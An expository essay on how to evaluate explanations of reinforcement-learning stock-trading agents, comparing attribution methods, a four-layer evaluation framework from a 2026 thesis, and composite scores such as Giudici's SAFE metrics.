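# Evaluating explanations of reinforcement-learning trading agents: several criteria or one interpretability score

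## Trading agents and the explanations made for them

A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a program that learns when to buy and sell by practising on past market data. Its trading rule is usually stored in a neural network, and nobody can read the strategy from the network's weights. Researchers therefore add explanations, such as a ranking of the market signals behind a purchase or a small decision tree that imitates the agent. These explanations can be wrong, unstable or unhelpful to the person who receives them, and researchers disagree about how to evaluate them. Some favour a single score, which would let a bank rank two systems at a glance. Others favour several scores, because an explanation may do well on one criterion and badly on another. Some distrust both approaches and accept only tests with the people who use the explanations.

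### One trading day

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation (the state), acts, and receives a number (the reward) that measures how the action turned out. Training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

In the master's thesis *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (University of Malta, 2026), Portelli trained four such agents to trade shares in the thirty companies of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American firms. Each step is one trading day, and the state is a list of numbers giving the cash in the account, the shares held in each company, their prices, and several indicators computed from past prices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025)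 uses a similar design for thirty stocks, with a state of 181 numbers, one for cash and six for each stock.

The action is one number between −1 and 1 for each company. Portelli limits a trade to 100 shares per company, so 0.5 means "buy 50 shares" and −1 means "sell 100". Even if the agent traded only whole shares, it would have 201 choices for each of thirty stocks. That makes about 10<sup>69</sup> possible combinations of trades a day, too many for anyone to understand the policy by listing what it does.

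The reward is the day's return less trading costs:

$$R_t = \frac{V_t - V_{t-1}}{V_{t-1}} - 0.001\,C_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the value of the portfolio and $C_t$ is the value traded that day as a fraction of the portfolio. The factor 0.001 is a fee of 0.1 per cent. Suppose the portfolio is worth 1,000,000 dollars and the agent buys 50 shares at 120 dollars, which is a trade of 6,000 dollars, or 0.006 of the portfolio. If the portfolio is worth 1,004,000 dollars before fees at the next close, the reward is 0.004 − 0.001 × 0.006 = 0.003994.

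FinRL, the open-source library on which Portelli built his experiment, offers several rewards. *FinRL* (2020) gives the logarithm of the ratio between new and old portfolio value, and *FinRL* (2021) adds the plain change in value and the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by its variability. During training, Portelli also divides the reward by 1 plus 0.05 times its recent volatility. For daily returns that vary by about 1 per cent, the divisor is 1.0005, so as written the adjustment changes almost nothing. His configuration also lists a penalty on idle cash, but the reward formula does not include it.

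Training maximises a discounted sum of rewards, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, in which later rewards count for less. The sum includes later rewards because an agent trained to maximise only the next day's reward would trade badly. With γ = 0.99, the value Portelli reports for two of his agents, a gain 100 days away counts for about 37 per cent of the same gain today. He trained each agent for 600,000 steps on data from January 2009 to June 2020, a period of roughly 2,900 trading days, so each agent went through the same history about 200 times before he tested it on the following year.

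His four training algorithms are common in this field. Each trains an actor network, which is the policy, together with a critic network, which estimates future reward.

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far one update can move the policy.
- Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and learns from short stretches of fresh experience.
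- Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) outputs one definite action for each state and learns from a large store of past experience.
- Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) adds a second critic to DDPG and updates the policy less often, because a single critic tends to overrate actions.

The limit in PPO is simple enough to write down. As set out in *MSPM*, a portfolio-management system built around PPO, training maximises the average of

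$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ is how much better the action was than the critic expected. Portelli sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Once an update has made a good action 20 per cent likelier, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further in that round.

### The indicators

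Traders used these summaries of past prices long before anyone gave them to a neural network.

| Indicator | What it measures | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Average Convergence Divergence (MACD) | A short moving average of the closing price minus a longer one | Positive when recent prices stand above their longer trend |
| Relative Strength Index (RSI) | Recent gains as a share of recent gains and losses together, from 0 to 100 | High: "overbought", may fall back. Low: "oversold" |
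| Commodity Channel Index (CCI) | The gap between the price and its moving average, relative to the usual size of that gap | Far from zero: an unusual price, a possible cue to trade |
| Directional Movement Index (DX) | The imbalance between upward and downward price movement | High: a strong trend, in either direction |
| Bollinger bands | A 20-day average price plus and minus a multiple of its standard deviation | Near the lower band: cheap by recent standards |
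| Turbulence | How unusual the day's returns across all the stocks are against recent history | One number for the whole market, high in a crisis |

The indicators overlap because they all derive from the same few price series. If MACD and RSI rise together, an explainer has to divide the credit between them, and the data may provide little basis for the split.

Portelli's thesis is also inconsistent about the Bollinger bands. One passage lists them among the agents' inputs, but according to an appendix, he computed them from closing prices later, during the attribution analysis. If the appendix is correct, the agents could not have responded directly to the bands, even though the bands appear in his attribution results.

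### Three ways to attribute a decision

A feature attribution assigns each input a number for its contribution to a decision. Three methods recur in work on trading agents. Below, $f$ is the model's output, such as the size of an order, and $x_i$ is one input.

Saliency is the steepness of the output at the current state:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a slight change in the input would change the order a lot.

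Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payout among the players of a team. Inputs take the place of players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ have today's values and the rest have reference values, such as their averages. With $N$ as the set of all inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

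The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the output when that input switches from its reference value to its actual value. The inputs switch one at a time, and the average covers every possible order. For 181 inputs there are about 3 × 10<sup>54</sup> sets of inputs to evaluate, so software has to estimate the values, usually with a method from the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) family.

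Integrated Gradients also starts from a reference state $x'$, but it moves all the inputs together along a straight line to today's state and adds up the steepness on the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Unlike saliency, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have the useful property that their contributions add up to the difference between today's output and the reference output.

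A toy policy with two inputs is enough to pull the three apart. Let $x_1$ be a trend signal and $x_2$ a signal that the share has dipped, each between 0 and 1, and let the order be

$$f = \min(1,\ x_1 + 2x_2)$$

where 1 is the largest purchase the agent may make. The reference is a day with neither signal, when it buys nothing. Today both signals are at 1, and the order is at its limit.

Saliency is zero for both inputs, since slightly weakening either signal would leave the order at the limit. Whichever signal is switched on first raises the order from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so averaging over the two possible sequences gives each signal a Shapley value of one half. For Integrated Gradients, the two signals rise together, and the order reaches its limit a third of the way along the line. The slopes are 1 and 2 up to that point and zero afterwards, so the contributions are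 1/3 and 2/3.

| | Order | Saliency (trend, dip) | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals at 1 | 1.0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Both signals at 0.2 | 0.6 | 1, 2 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.40 |

On the quieter day in the second row, the order is below its limit, so the policy is a plain weighted sum and all three methods rank the inputs alike. At the limit they disagree, although none of them is wrong. Saliency measures the effect of a small nudge. The Shapley values reflect that either signal alone would have produced the full order, and Integrated Gradients reflects the dip signal's greater weight on the way up to the limit. Disagreement between two methods therefore does not by itself show that one has misdescribed the agent.

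The attributions also depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is a day with a full trend signal and no dip, both the Shapley values and Integrated Gradients fall to zero, because the agent would have bought the maximum on that day anyway.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

Explainers of this kind were developed for ordinary prediction, such as labeling photographs, where the label for one photograph has no effect on the next. The first difference in trading is that the reward arrives late. The toy calculation explains the size of today's order, but not why the order should pay off two months from now. The action, the return the agent expects from it, and the money it went on to make need separate explanations, because an attribution for one is not an attribution for the others. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Guan and Liu, 2021), for instance,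 used Integrated Gradients to connect features with the reward.

The agent also changes its own state. Cash and shares held are inputs to the policy, and both result from earlier trades. If the largest attribution for a sale falls on the number of Apple shares in the account, the explanation leads back to the purchases of those shares and the signals that prompted them weeks before.

De-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2025) point out in *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* that markets are volatile and their behaviour shifts over time, unlike the games and robots on which researchers developed most of these algorithms. A ranking of features from a calm year may not hold in a crash. Simply holding the Dow would have earned 33 per cent in Portelli's test year, July 2020 to June 2021, so his results describe agents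 in a strongly rising market.

### One method, judged by eye

Early studies mostly applied an off-the-shelf explainer to one trained agent and discussed the resulting plots. Kumar, Vishal and Ravi (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning on Financial Stock Trading using SHAP*, did this with a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Their agent had two actions, buy and sell, and its inputs were daily prices over a 30-day window. They worked with the thirty stocks of the Dow and the thirty of the Sensex, the main index of the Bombay exchange, one stock at a time, training on data from January 2014 to May 2021 and testing on the following year.

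SHAP then divided each predicted reward among the 30 days, and the study discusses ten of the resulting plots. For each plot, it interprets a prediction above the model's average as profit and one below it as loss. For State Bank of India, the model predicted a reward of 10.743 from buying, which was below average, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the trader should not buy. For Bajaj Finance, it predicted −2,821.986, which was above average, and they recommend buying. Both verdicts compare the prediction only with the model's own average, so neither depends on what the share price did next.

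A deep Q-network chooses between buying and selling by comparing the reward it predicts for each. Attributions for one predicted reward therefore do not explain the choice, which depends on the difference between the two. Each bar in the plots also stands for a whole day, so a reader cannot tell which of the day's prices mattered.

The readings by eye are unreliable even on their own terms. In the Apple plot, Kumar and colleagues describe one day with a contribution of −1.35 as having little influence, and four others, at 0.55, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.23, as dominating it, although those four add up to only 1.29. The discussion of American Express repeats the same four numbers for the same four days, which looks like a copying error. No measurement in the study would have caught either mistake, because the study does not test its explanations. It checks neither whether the highlighted days drove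 the prediction nor whether the attributions would hold up after a small change in prices.

Later work can also overstate untested findings. Portelli credits this study with showing that moving averages and the relative strength index drive most of the agent's trades. But the agent received neither as an input, and Kumar and colleagues list technical indicators as future work.

De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues went further by using three explainers and running a check. Their PPO agent divided a portfolio among Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, Sony, Visa and cash. Its 20 inputs were the four daily prices of each stock. They trained it on data from 2015 and 2016 and examined it on data from 2017. To explain the agent, they recorded its states and actions and built separate models from the record. The Shapley values come from one of these models, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees),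 so whether they describe the agent as well as the forest depends on how closely the forest imitates the agent. The researchers report no figure for this.

De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca found that Apple's closing price was their trading agent's most important input. To explain single decisions, they used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case. In their main example, the agent put 21 per cent of the portfolio into Apple, its largest allocation to that stock. An equal split among six assets would be about 17 per cent, so the explanation had to account for a tilt of about four percentage points. The published article reports that the previous day's high price of Visa contributed 1.02 to this allocation and Alibaba's close another 0.96, with no significant contributions in the other direction. Contributions of that size make little sense for a weight of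 0.21. The preprint, *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presents 1.02 as the value of the Visa feature, which fits the data much better because the study rescales prices to lie near 1. The published article therefore seems to report a price as a contribution.

The article also describes a hypothetical investor who is puzzled that Alibaba's opening price raised the allocation to Apple. The investor then remembers good news about Alibaba, which lifted the whole technology sector, and finds the model's sensitivity reassuring. This story is plausible, but if the attribution had been negative, the investor could have remembered that money was moving out of Apple and into Alibaba. Because the investor could find a story to fit either sign, finding one does not test the explanation. The article leaves studies with real investors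 to future work.

De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues repeated the calculation of Shapley values 50 times with different random seeds, a check that is not in the preprint. The variance across seeds was below 10<sup>−7</sup>, and they conclude that the method is consistent and robust. This is evidence that the values are repeatable, which is more than most early work offers. But as they describe it, the repetition covered only the forest and its Shapley values, without retraining the agent or changing the market data. A procedure that always ranked Apple's closing price first, whatever the agent did, would also pass this check.

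*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) still uses plots of this kind, charting SHAP contributions from the actor network for a holding in Oracle through 2020 next to the stock's returns. Portelli responded by replacing the earlier studies' commentary with measurements, sorted into four layers: feature attribution, stability, the policy itself, and reward.

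## The case for reporting several criteria in layers

Portelli keeps his four layers apart because an explanation can fail in largely unrelated ways. He writes that studies of financial agents judge explanations by "multiple complementary criteria rather than a single aggregate score". This view is appealing largely because each kind of failure needs a different repair, and an average does not show which repair is needed.

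Suppose a risk manager receives a chart that attributes an agent's purchase of Boeing shares mostly to the relative strength index. If the order barely depends on that index, the chart is unfaithful and the manager needs a better explainer. If the chart is faithful but would change completely if Boeing's price moved by a few cents, averaging the explanations of many similar days would help. Even a faithful and stable chart may not let the manager predict what the agent will do next month. Predicting that requires a description of the whole policy. If the chart has none of these problems but purchases of this kind lose money, the problem lies with the agent, and changing the explainer won't fix it.

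An average would fall in all of these cases. It would also give the same score to an explainer with 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for stability as to one with 0.6 for both. The first explainer might be good enough for an annual review of the signals an agent relies on, because much of the noise cancels out over a year of explanations. It would be a poor choice for a trader who reads one explanation each morning.

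A good result on one criterion can make a failure on another more dangerous. An unfaithful explanation is harder to spot if it stays the same all year than if it changes from day to day, because its stability makes it look trustworthy. An average of the criteria would still count that stability in its favour.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who see an unexpected explanation cannot reliably tell whether the explainer has misdescribed a sound model or correctly described a flawed one. A separate test of faithfulness helps to distinguish these cases, but not once its result is blended with those of three other tests.

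### The works behind the claim

Portelli supports his statement about common practice with three citations, and they vary a good deal in how much they support it.

The study by Kumar, Vishal and Ravi is the weakest because it did not test its explanations. Portelli elsewhere lists it among typical studies that leave open whether the attributions are faithful, lead to readable rules or match financial results. But he also credits it with correlating attribution scores with realised returns, a test it does not contain.

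The second citation is a literature review, *Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, in which Weber, Carl and Hinz (2024) screened 2,022 articles and classified the 60 they kept by explanation method and goal. They found plenty of work on risk management, portfolio optimisation and the stock market, but little on money laundering. Classifying methods by goal doesn't show how to score them, but Portelli does take a relevant point from the review, that usefulness depends on the user. An auditor wants to verify compliance, while a trader wants new ideas for a strategy. If so, a single set of weights would not suit every user.

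*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, is the most relevant of the three. It uses six games, including Lunar Lander, Pong and a commercial basketball game, but no markets. Xiong and colleagues report four measures of faithfulness, one of stability, and the time each explainer takes, all in separate columns. They never combine these results, but they do not argue against combining them.

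Their results do give a good reason to report the criteria separately. In Cart Pole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they tested an explainer called TabularSHAP, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to the agent's behaviour and computes SHAP values from the trees. When they blanked out the features that TabularSHAP ranked highest, the agent's choices matched its original ones with an average score of 0.134. When they blanked out the lowest-ranked features, the score was 0.960. Both were the best results of the seven explainers. But when they instead added a little noise to the features, the agent's output moved by 0.452 for the top-ranked features and 0.522 for the bottom-ranked ones, so the ranking was reversed on this test.

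Xiong and colleagues attribute the poor result to the noise tests, which they consider theoretically shaky. They may be right, but readers can debate this only because the table reports both results. The example also complicates the case for a profile, since the two results come from different measures of the same criterion. A profile with a single "faithfulness" column would have hidden the conflict just as an overall score would.

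Portelli's discussion makes three recommendations without distinguishing them: to use more than one explainer, to judge explanations on more than one criterion, and to leave the results uncombined. Xiong and colleagues follow all three but give no reasons for the third, which is the one in dispute. A researcher could accept the first two and still compute a composite score. The case against doing so depends on the argument that such a score can hide failures, and on whether separate layers reveal those failures in practice.

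### One experiment for all four layers

Portelli used the same four trained agents throughout. He gave each one a million dollars at the start of the test year, which ran for 251 trading days from July 2020 to June 2021. He mostly kept the software's standard settings so that differences between explanations would reflect the algorithms rather than tuning.

The evaluation began with financial results, to check that the agents were worth explaining. Three of the four had a higher Sharpe ratio than the Dow, and DDPG's was slightly lower. The table compares the agents' annualised returns and largest falls from a peak with FinRL's published results for the same algorithms and test period.

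| Agent | Return, FinRL | Return, Portelli | Largest fall, FinRL | Largest fall, Portelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 46.65% | 46.65% | 7.59% | 7.60% |
| PPO | 41.90% | 38.66% | 9.41% | 22.67% |
| DDPG | 40.34% | 32.86% | 8.10% | 7.98% |
| TD3 | 39.38% | 38.09% | 8.92% | 8.76% |

Portelli attributes the differences to chance in training and to different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. He trained each agent with one seed, 42. If another training run can more than double PPO's worst loss, it may well also change which signals PPO relies on. His results therefore describe four particular networks, and his comparison of two families of algorithms uses only two networks from each.

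He also labelled market regimes, which the original FinRL experiment did not do. A day is bullish if $r_t > \mu_r + \sigma_r$, bearish if $r_t < \mu_r - \sigma_r$, and sideways otherwise, where $r_t$ is the rolling return, $\mu_r$ its mean and $\sigma_r$ its volatility over 60 days. He used the labels only to sort the results afterwards.

For a roughly bell-shaped series, a rule like this would label about two-thirds of days sideways. But of the 30,276 decision records that Portelli compiled for his later experiment with written explanations, 68 per cent are bullish, 32 per cent sideways and 0.4 per cent bearish. His definition does not specify the period over which he took the mean. A mean from calmer years would help explain why so much of a strong year counts as bullish. Because only 120 records are bearish, his comparisons across regimes are in practice between rising and flat markets.

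### What each layer does

| Layer | Question | Input | Output | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature attribution over time | Which signals drive the orders, and when? | The agent and its daily states | Feature rankings, overall and for 60-day windows | Agreement between explainers |
| 2. Stability and regimes | Are the attributions faithful and stable? | Layer 1 attributions, altered states, regime labels | Results for each agent and explainer | AIM, AUM, RIS (explained below) |
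| 3. Readable surrogate | Can a few rules imitate the policy? | Daily states and simplified actions | A small decision tree | Surrogate fidelity, size of the tree |
| 4. Reward attribution | Do the attributions line up with returns? | Layer 1 attributions and daily rewards | A weight for each feature | Share of return variation explained, agreement between explainers |

**Layer 1** applies SHAP, Integrated Gradients, saliency and GradientSHAP, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses randomly chosen reference states. Portelli left out LIME because fitting a new model for every decision is slow and each model covers only a small neighbourhood. He averaged the size of each attribution over rolling windows of 60 trading days, so that a heatmap could show how each signal's influence changed over the year.

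To compare two explainers, he took the twenty highest-ranked features from each and computed Kendall's τ on the features that appear in both lists. Without ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of shared features, $C$ is the number of pairs that both explainers put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Portelli required only five shared features. Two explainers could therefore disagree about fifteen of their top twenty features and still get a perfect 1, provided they ranked the other five alike.

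**Layer 2** takes its measures from XRL-Bench. To measure faithfulness, Portelli blanked out features in the order of their attributions and recorded how often a model still predicted the agent's action. Accuracy on Important features Masked (AIM) blanks the highest-ranked features first, and Accuracy on Unimportant features Masked (AUM) blanks the lowest-ranked first. Each summarises accuracy over all numbers of blanked features. If the ranking is good, AIM should be lower than the accuracy from blanking features at random, and AUM higher.

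"Blanking out" a feature here means setting it to zero. Portelli had rescaled every feature to run from −1 to 1, so zero is the middle of its range. Blanking out the relative strength index therefore replaces it with a mid-range reading, which still gives some information about the market, though usually not much.

For stability he used Relative Input Stability (RIS), which compares the relative change in an explanation with the relative change in the input:

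$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert (x - x')/x \right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the original state, $x'$ is a nearby one, and $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are their attributions. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the inputs move by 2 per cent and the attributions by 6 per cent, the ratio is 3. Lower values are better. Portelli reports the median over the test days.

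**Layer 3** replaces the neural network with a decision tree that a person can read. The agent sends thirty orders a day, too many for a small tree to reproduce, so Portelli averaged them and rounded the result to −1, 0 or 1, for Sell, Hold or Buy. A day counts as Buy when the agent buys a net average of more than 50 shares per company. If it buys 100 shares in each of fifteen companies and sells 100 in each of the other fifteen, the average is zero and the day counts as Hold, even though the agent has traded the maximum amount. The tree can therefore describe when the agent buys or sells overall, but not which companies it prefers.

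**Layer 4** turns to money. For each 60-day window $k$, Portelli modelled the average daily reward as a weighted sum of the attributions in that window:

$$R_k^{(60)} = \sum_i \beta_i\,\tilde a_{i,k} + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\tilde a_{i,k}$ is the rescaled attribution of feature $i$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the part of the return that the attributions leave unexplained. A positive weight $\beta_i$ means that returns tended to be higher when the agent relied more on feature $i$. He then grouped the weights into three families: momentum, direction of trend, and volatility bands.

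In the closest precedent, Guan and Liu used Integrated Gradients to define the coefficients of a linear model that relates the reward to the features themselves. Portelli instead uses the attributions as the explanatory variables. His weights therefore concern how much the agent relied on an indicator, and a high indicator value does not by itself imply a high attribution.

### How far the layers check one another

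The order of the layers is part of the argument. According to Portelli, each layer "constrains and cross-checks the previous ones", so an inconsistency would appear as a disagreement between layers. Layer 1 lists the important signals, and layer 2 tests whether the list is sound. The tree in layer 3 should use the same signals, and layer 4 should connect them with the returns. If the layers were independent, agreement among all four would be strong evidence.

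They are less independent than this suggests. The masking test in layer 2 runs the masked states through a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that Portelli trained to predict the agent's Buy, Hold and Sell labels, rather than through the agent itself. The regression was right on only 44 to 54 per cent of test days, depending on the agent. An attribution could describe the agent perfectly and still fail the test because the regression relies on other features. A poor attribution could also pass. Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the original model's outputs before and after masking, and Portelli could have done the same.

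RIS does go back to the original explainer, but it compares that explainer's explanations only with each other. It can therefore show that two nearly identical days received different explanations, but not that both explanations were wrong.

The decision tree is a better check because Portelli fitted it to the agent's actions without using the attributions, but its reported importances conflict with layer 1. Bollinger bands are among the most important inputs of all four agents in layer 1. In layer 3, the reported importances of MACD, the relative strength index, the commodity channel index, directional movement and turbulence add up to 1 for every agent, which leaves nothing for the bands. Portelli still writes that thresholds on the bands govern many of the key branches, and he presents the two layers as agreeing.

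This may stem from the confusion over whether the agents received the bands. If they did not, the attributions for the bands must have come from another model, since Integrated Gradients and saliency cannot assign values to inputs the network never receives. If they did, the trees either lacked or ignored the inputs that layer 1 ranks highest. Either way, the layers are inconsistent. The layered design made this possible to find, which supports separate reporting, but someone still had to compare the layers.

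The only new evidence in layer 4 is the returns. Everything else comes from layer 1, so a mistaken attribution there carries into the regression. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP produced almost the same importance profiles in layer 1, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. Similar inputs to the same regression should give similar weights, so the explainers' agreement in layer 4 adds little evidence, although Portelli treats it as support for the whole framework.

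### Other ways to divide the question

Researchers who agree on using several criteria still disagree about which ones. *PRUDEX-Compass* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the trading agent as a whole on six axes: profitability, risk control, universality (whether the agent works across countries, assets and time scales), diversity, reliability and explainability. All of Portelli's layers would fit within explainability.

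The compass is a diagram with a star in the middle and a ring around it. The star shows how well an agent does on each axis, from 0 to 100. The market average, meaning a strategy that puts equal money into every asset, scores 50. A result at least 20 per cent better than that scores 100, and one at least 20 per cent worse scores 0. The ring has places for 17 measures, and a mark means only that researchers reported the measure, so an agent could fail all 17 tests and still have a full ring.

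Sun and colleagues say that the ring shows how complete an evaluation is and the star shows how good the results are. The ring has no measures for explainability. They leave these to future work because they found few trading agents with a solid design for explainability. They nevertheless state in their abstract that their own agent, AlphaMix+, outperforms the market average on all six axes. This comparison is strange for explainability, because the market average represents investing the same amount in everything, which is about as clear as a trading strategy can be.

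The compass is more useful for its measures of reliability, which include the variation in performance across random seeds and the results of retraining over several test periods. Portelli's experiment used one seed and one test year, so it would get neither mark. A detailed profile of explanations can thus leave out whether the agent itself performs reliably.

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues covers explainable AI in general and considers only measures that a computer can calculate without human subjects. They assembled 41 groups of measures from 362 publications and sorted them under seven qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Fidelity and continuity are close to what Portelli tests in layer 2, but his reward attribution has no obvious place on the list.

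Portelli's layers 1, 3 and 4 are different kinds of explanation. They correspond closely to the three kinds in Xiong and colleagues' survey of the field, which separates methods that explain the agent's response to a state, its model and its reward. Layer 2 is a set of quality tests, and Portelli applies it only to layer 1. Dembinsky and colleagues instead treat the type of explanation and the quality being tested as separate dimensions, so any quality can be tested for any type. This exposes a gap in the four layers. Portelli measures how well each decision tree imitates its agent, but not whether the tree would keep the same rules if it were fitted to slightly different days. A tree whose rules change that easily would be a poor basis for an audit, however well it matched the agent.

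Using more criteria also has drawbacks. The earlier reviews that Dembinsky and colleagues compare use between one and twelve criteria. Most include faithfulness under various names, but they differ widely on the rest. Even the list of seven criteria, applied to Portelli's four agents and four explainers, would produce 112 results before splitting them by market regime, and a bank choosing between two agents would still have to decide which results mattered most.

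## The case for a single score

A bank with 112 results for four agents still has to choose one to deploy. Whoever chooses gives some results more weight than others, even if nobody writes the weights down. Supporters of a single score want the weights written down beforehand so that an auditor can question them.

A profile of separate scores may leave most comparisons undecided. *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Giudici's slides for the Bank of Finland, compares five neural networks that predict bitcoin prices. The two means on the right, which are not in the slides, combine his three measures in different ways.

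| Model | Robustness | Accuracy | Explainability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RBF | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| NNAR | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| LSTM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| GRU | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

If higher is better in every column, the profile rules out only NNAR, which MLP and RBF beat on all three measures. Each of the remaining four models beats each of the others on at least one measure, so a firm that wants one model has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for explainability.

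GRU has the highest arithmetic mean despite its explainability of 0.18, which is the kind of hidden failure that critics of averages worry about. With the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three values, one low value pulls the whole score down, and RBF ranks first. The geometric mean also separates the two explainers that have the same arithmetic mean. The one with 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for stability gets 0.52, and the one with 0.6 for both gets 0.60. A firm that wants a stricter score can use the lowest value, which gives 0.3 and 0.6. The complaint that a score hides failures is therefore much stronger against the arithmetic mean than against single scores in general.

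A developer can't work out what to repair from any of these scores. But a bank can publish the separate results underneath the score, and most supporters of composite scores would have no reason to object.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Researchers who report a separate score for each criterion can put their best score in the abstract and leave the others in a table. They have many different results to choose from, because even measures of the same criterion can disagree completely.

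*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses two measures for an explanation that marks certain inputs as important. Sufficiency is how much the model's output falls when only those inputs remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when those inputs are deleted, and a large fall is good.

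When both signals are 1, the toy policy min(1, x₁ + 2x₂) places a full order. Suppose an explanation names the dip signal as the reason. The agent still places the full order with only the dip signal, so the explanation has perfect sufficiency. But the agent also places the full order with only the trend signal, so the explanation has the worst possible comprehensiveness. A supporter of the explanation could report sufficiency and a critic could report comprehensiveness, and both would be using a standard measure of faithfulness.

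Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either can also conflict with a third measure, infidelity, which is the squared difference between the output change that the attributions predict and the actual change. Measures also disagree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explainers for models that read documents, found two faithfulness measures whose rankings did not correlate with those of the others.

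Fixing the formula before the experiment takes this freedom away, but choosing it afterwards makes the problem worse, because researchers can then pick the weights as well as the measures. Deciding in advance matters more than merging the measures, and a researcher could get much of the same protection by naming one main measure beforehand. Shanklin and colleagues, who do not recommend merging, want each choice within a measure to be justified by the setting, for example by the rules for the letters in which American lenders must explain a refusal. The weights in a composite would need the same kind of justification.

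### The SAFE metrics

The most developed composite score in finance comes from Paolo Giudici and his colleagues at the University of Pavia. Their SAFE framework covers security (meaning robustness), accuracy, fairness and explainability. Its Rank Graduation measures all use one calculation, which compares two rankings of the same cases.

Take a list of $n$ values. Let $D_i$ be the sum of its $i$ largest values, $A_i$ the sum of its $i$ smallest, and $P_i$ the sum of the $i$ values that a second list ranks lowest. Then

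$$RG = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i - P_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i - A_i)}$$

Suppose an agent buys 10, 20 and 30 shares in three companies, and would swap the order of the two smallest purchases without the relative strength index. The sums $D_i$ are 30, 50 and 60, the sums $A_i$ are 10, 30 and 60, and the sums $P_i$ are 20, 30 and 60. The result is 30/40, or 0.75. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give 0, and a random ranking gives about 0.5.

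Chen, Giudici and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers*, obtain three measures by changing what they compare:

- Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA) compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes.
- Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR) compares its predictions before and after a disturbance to the data.
- Rank Graduation Explainability (RGE) compares its predictions with and without a feature.

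All three measure agreement between rankings on a common scale, so averaging them is less arbitrary than averaging, say, a percentage and a running time.

RGR and RGE would carry over to a trading agent easily, because they need only the agent's own orders. RGA is harder to apply, because there is no correct order to compare with the agent's order, whereas a credit model's prediction can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repaid. A bank could use the next day's returns, but that would penalise an agent for trades meant to pay off in two months.

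RGE also differs from the faithfulness and stability tests in Portelli's thesis because it measures how the model's predictions depend on its inputs, without using an explainer. A SAFE score could help a bank choose between two agents, but it could not show whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients explains either of them better.

Anyone who adds RGE to other measures has to know whether a high value means that the model relies on a feature heavily or hardly at all. Under the formula, a feature gets 1 if removing it changes nothing. But a sample report in Giudici's slides gives race a value of 0.0001 and describes this as the lowest explainability. Under the formula, that value would mean that removing race almost reverses the model's ranking of applicants. More likely, the software subtracts the result from 1, so 0.0001 means the model hardly uses race.

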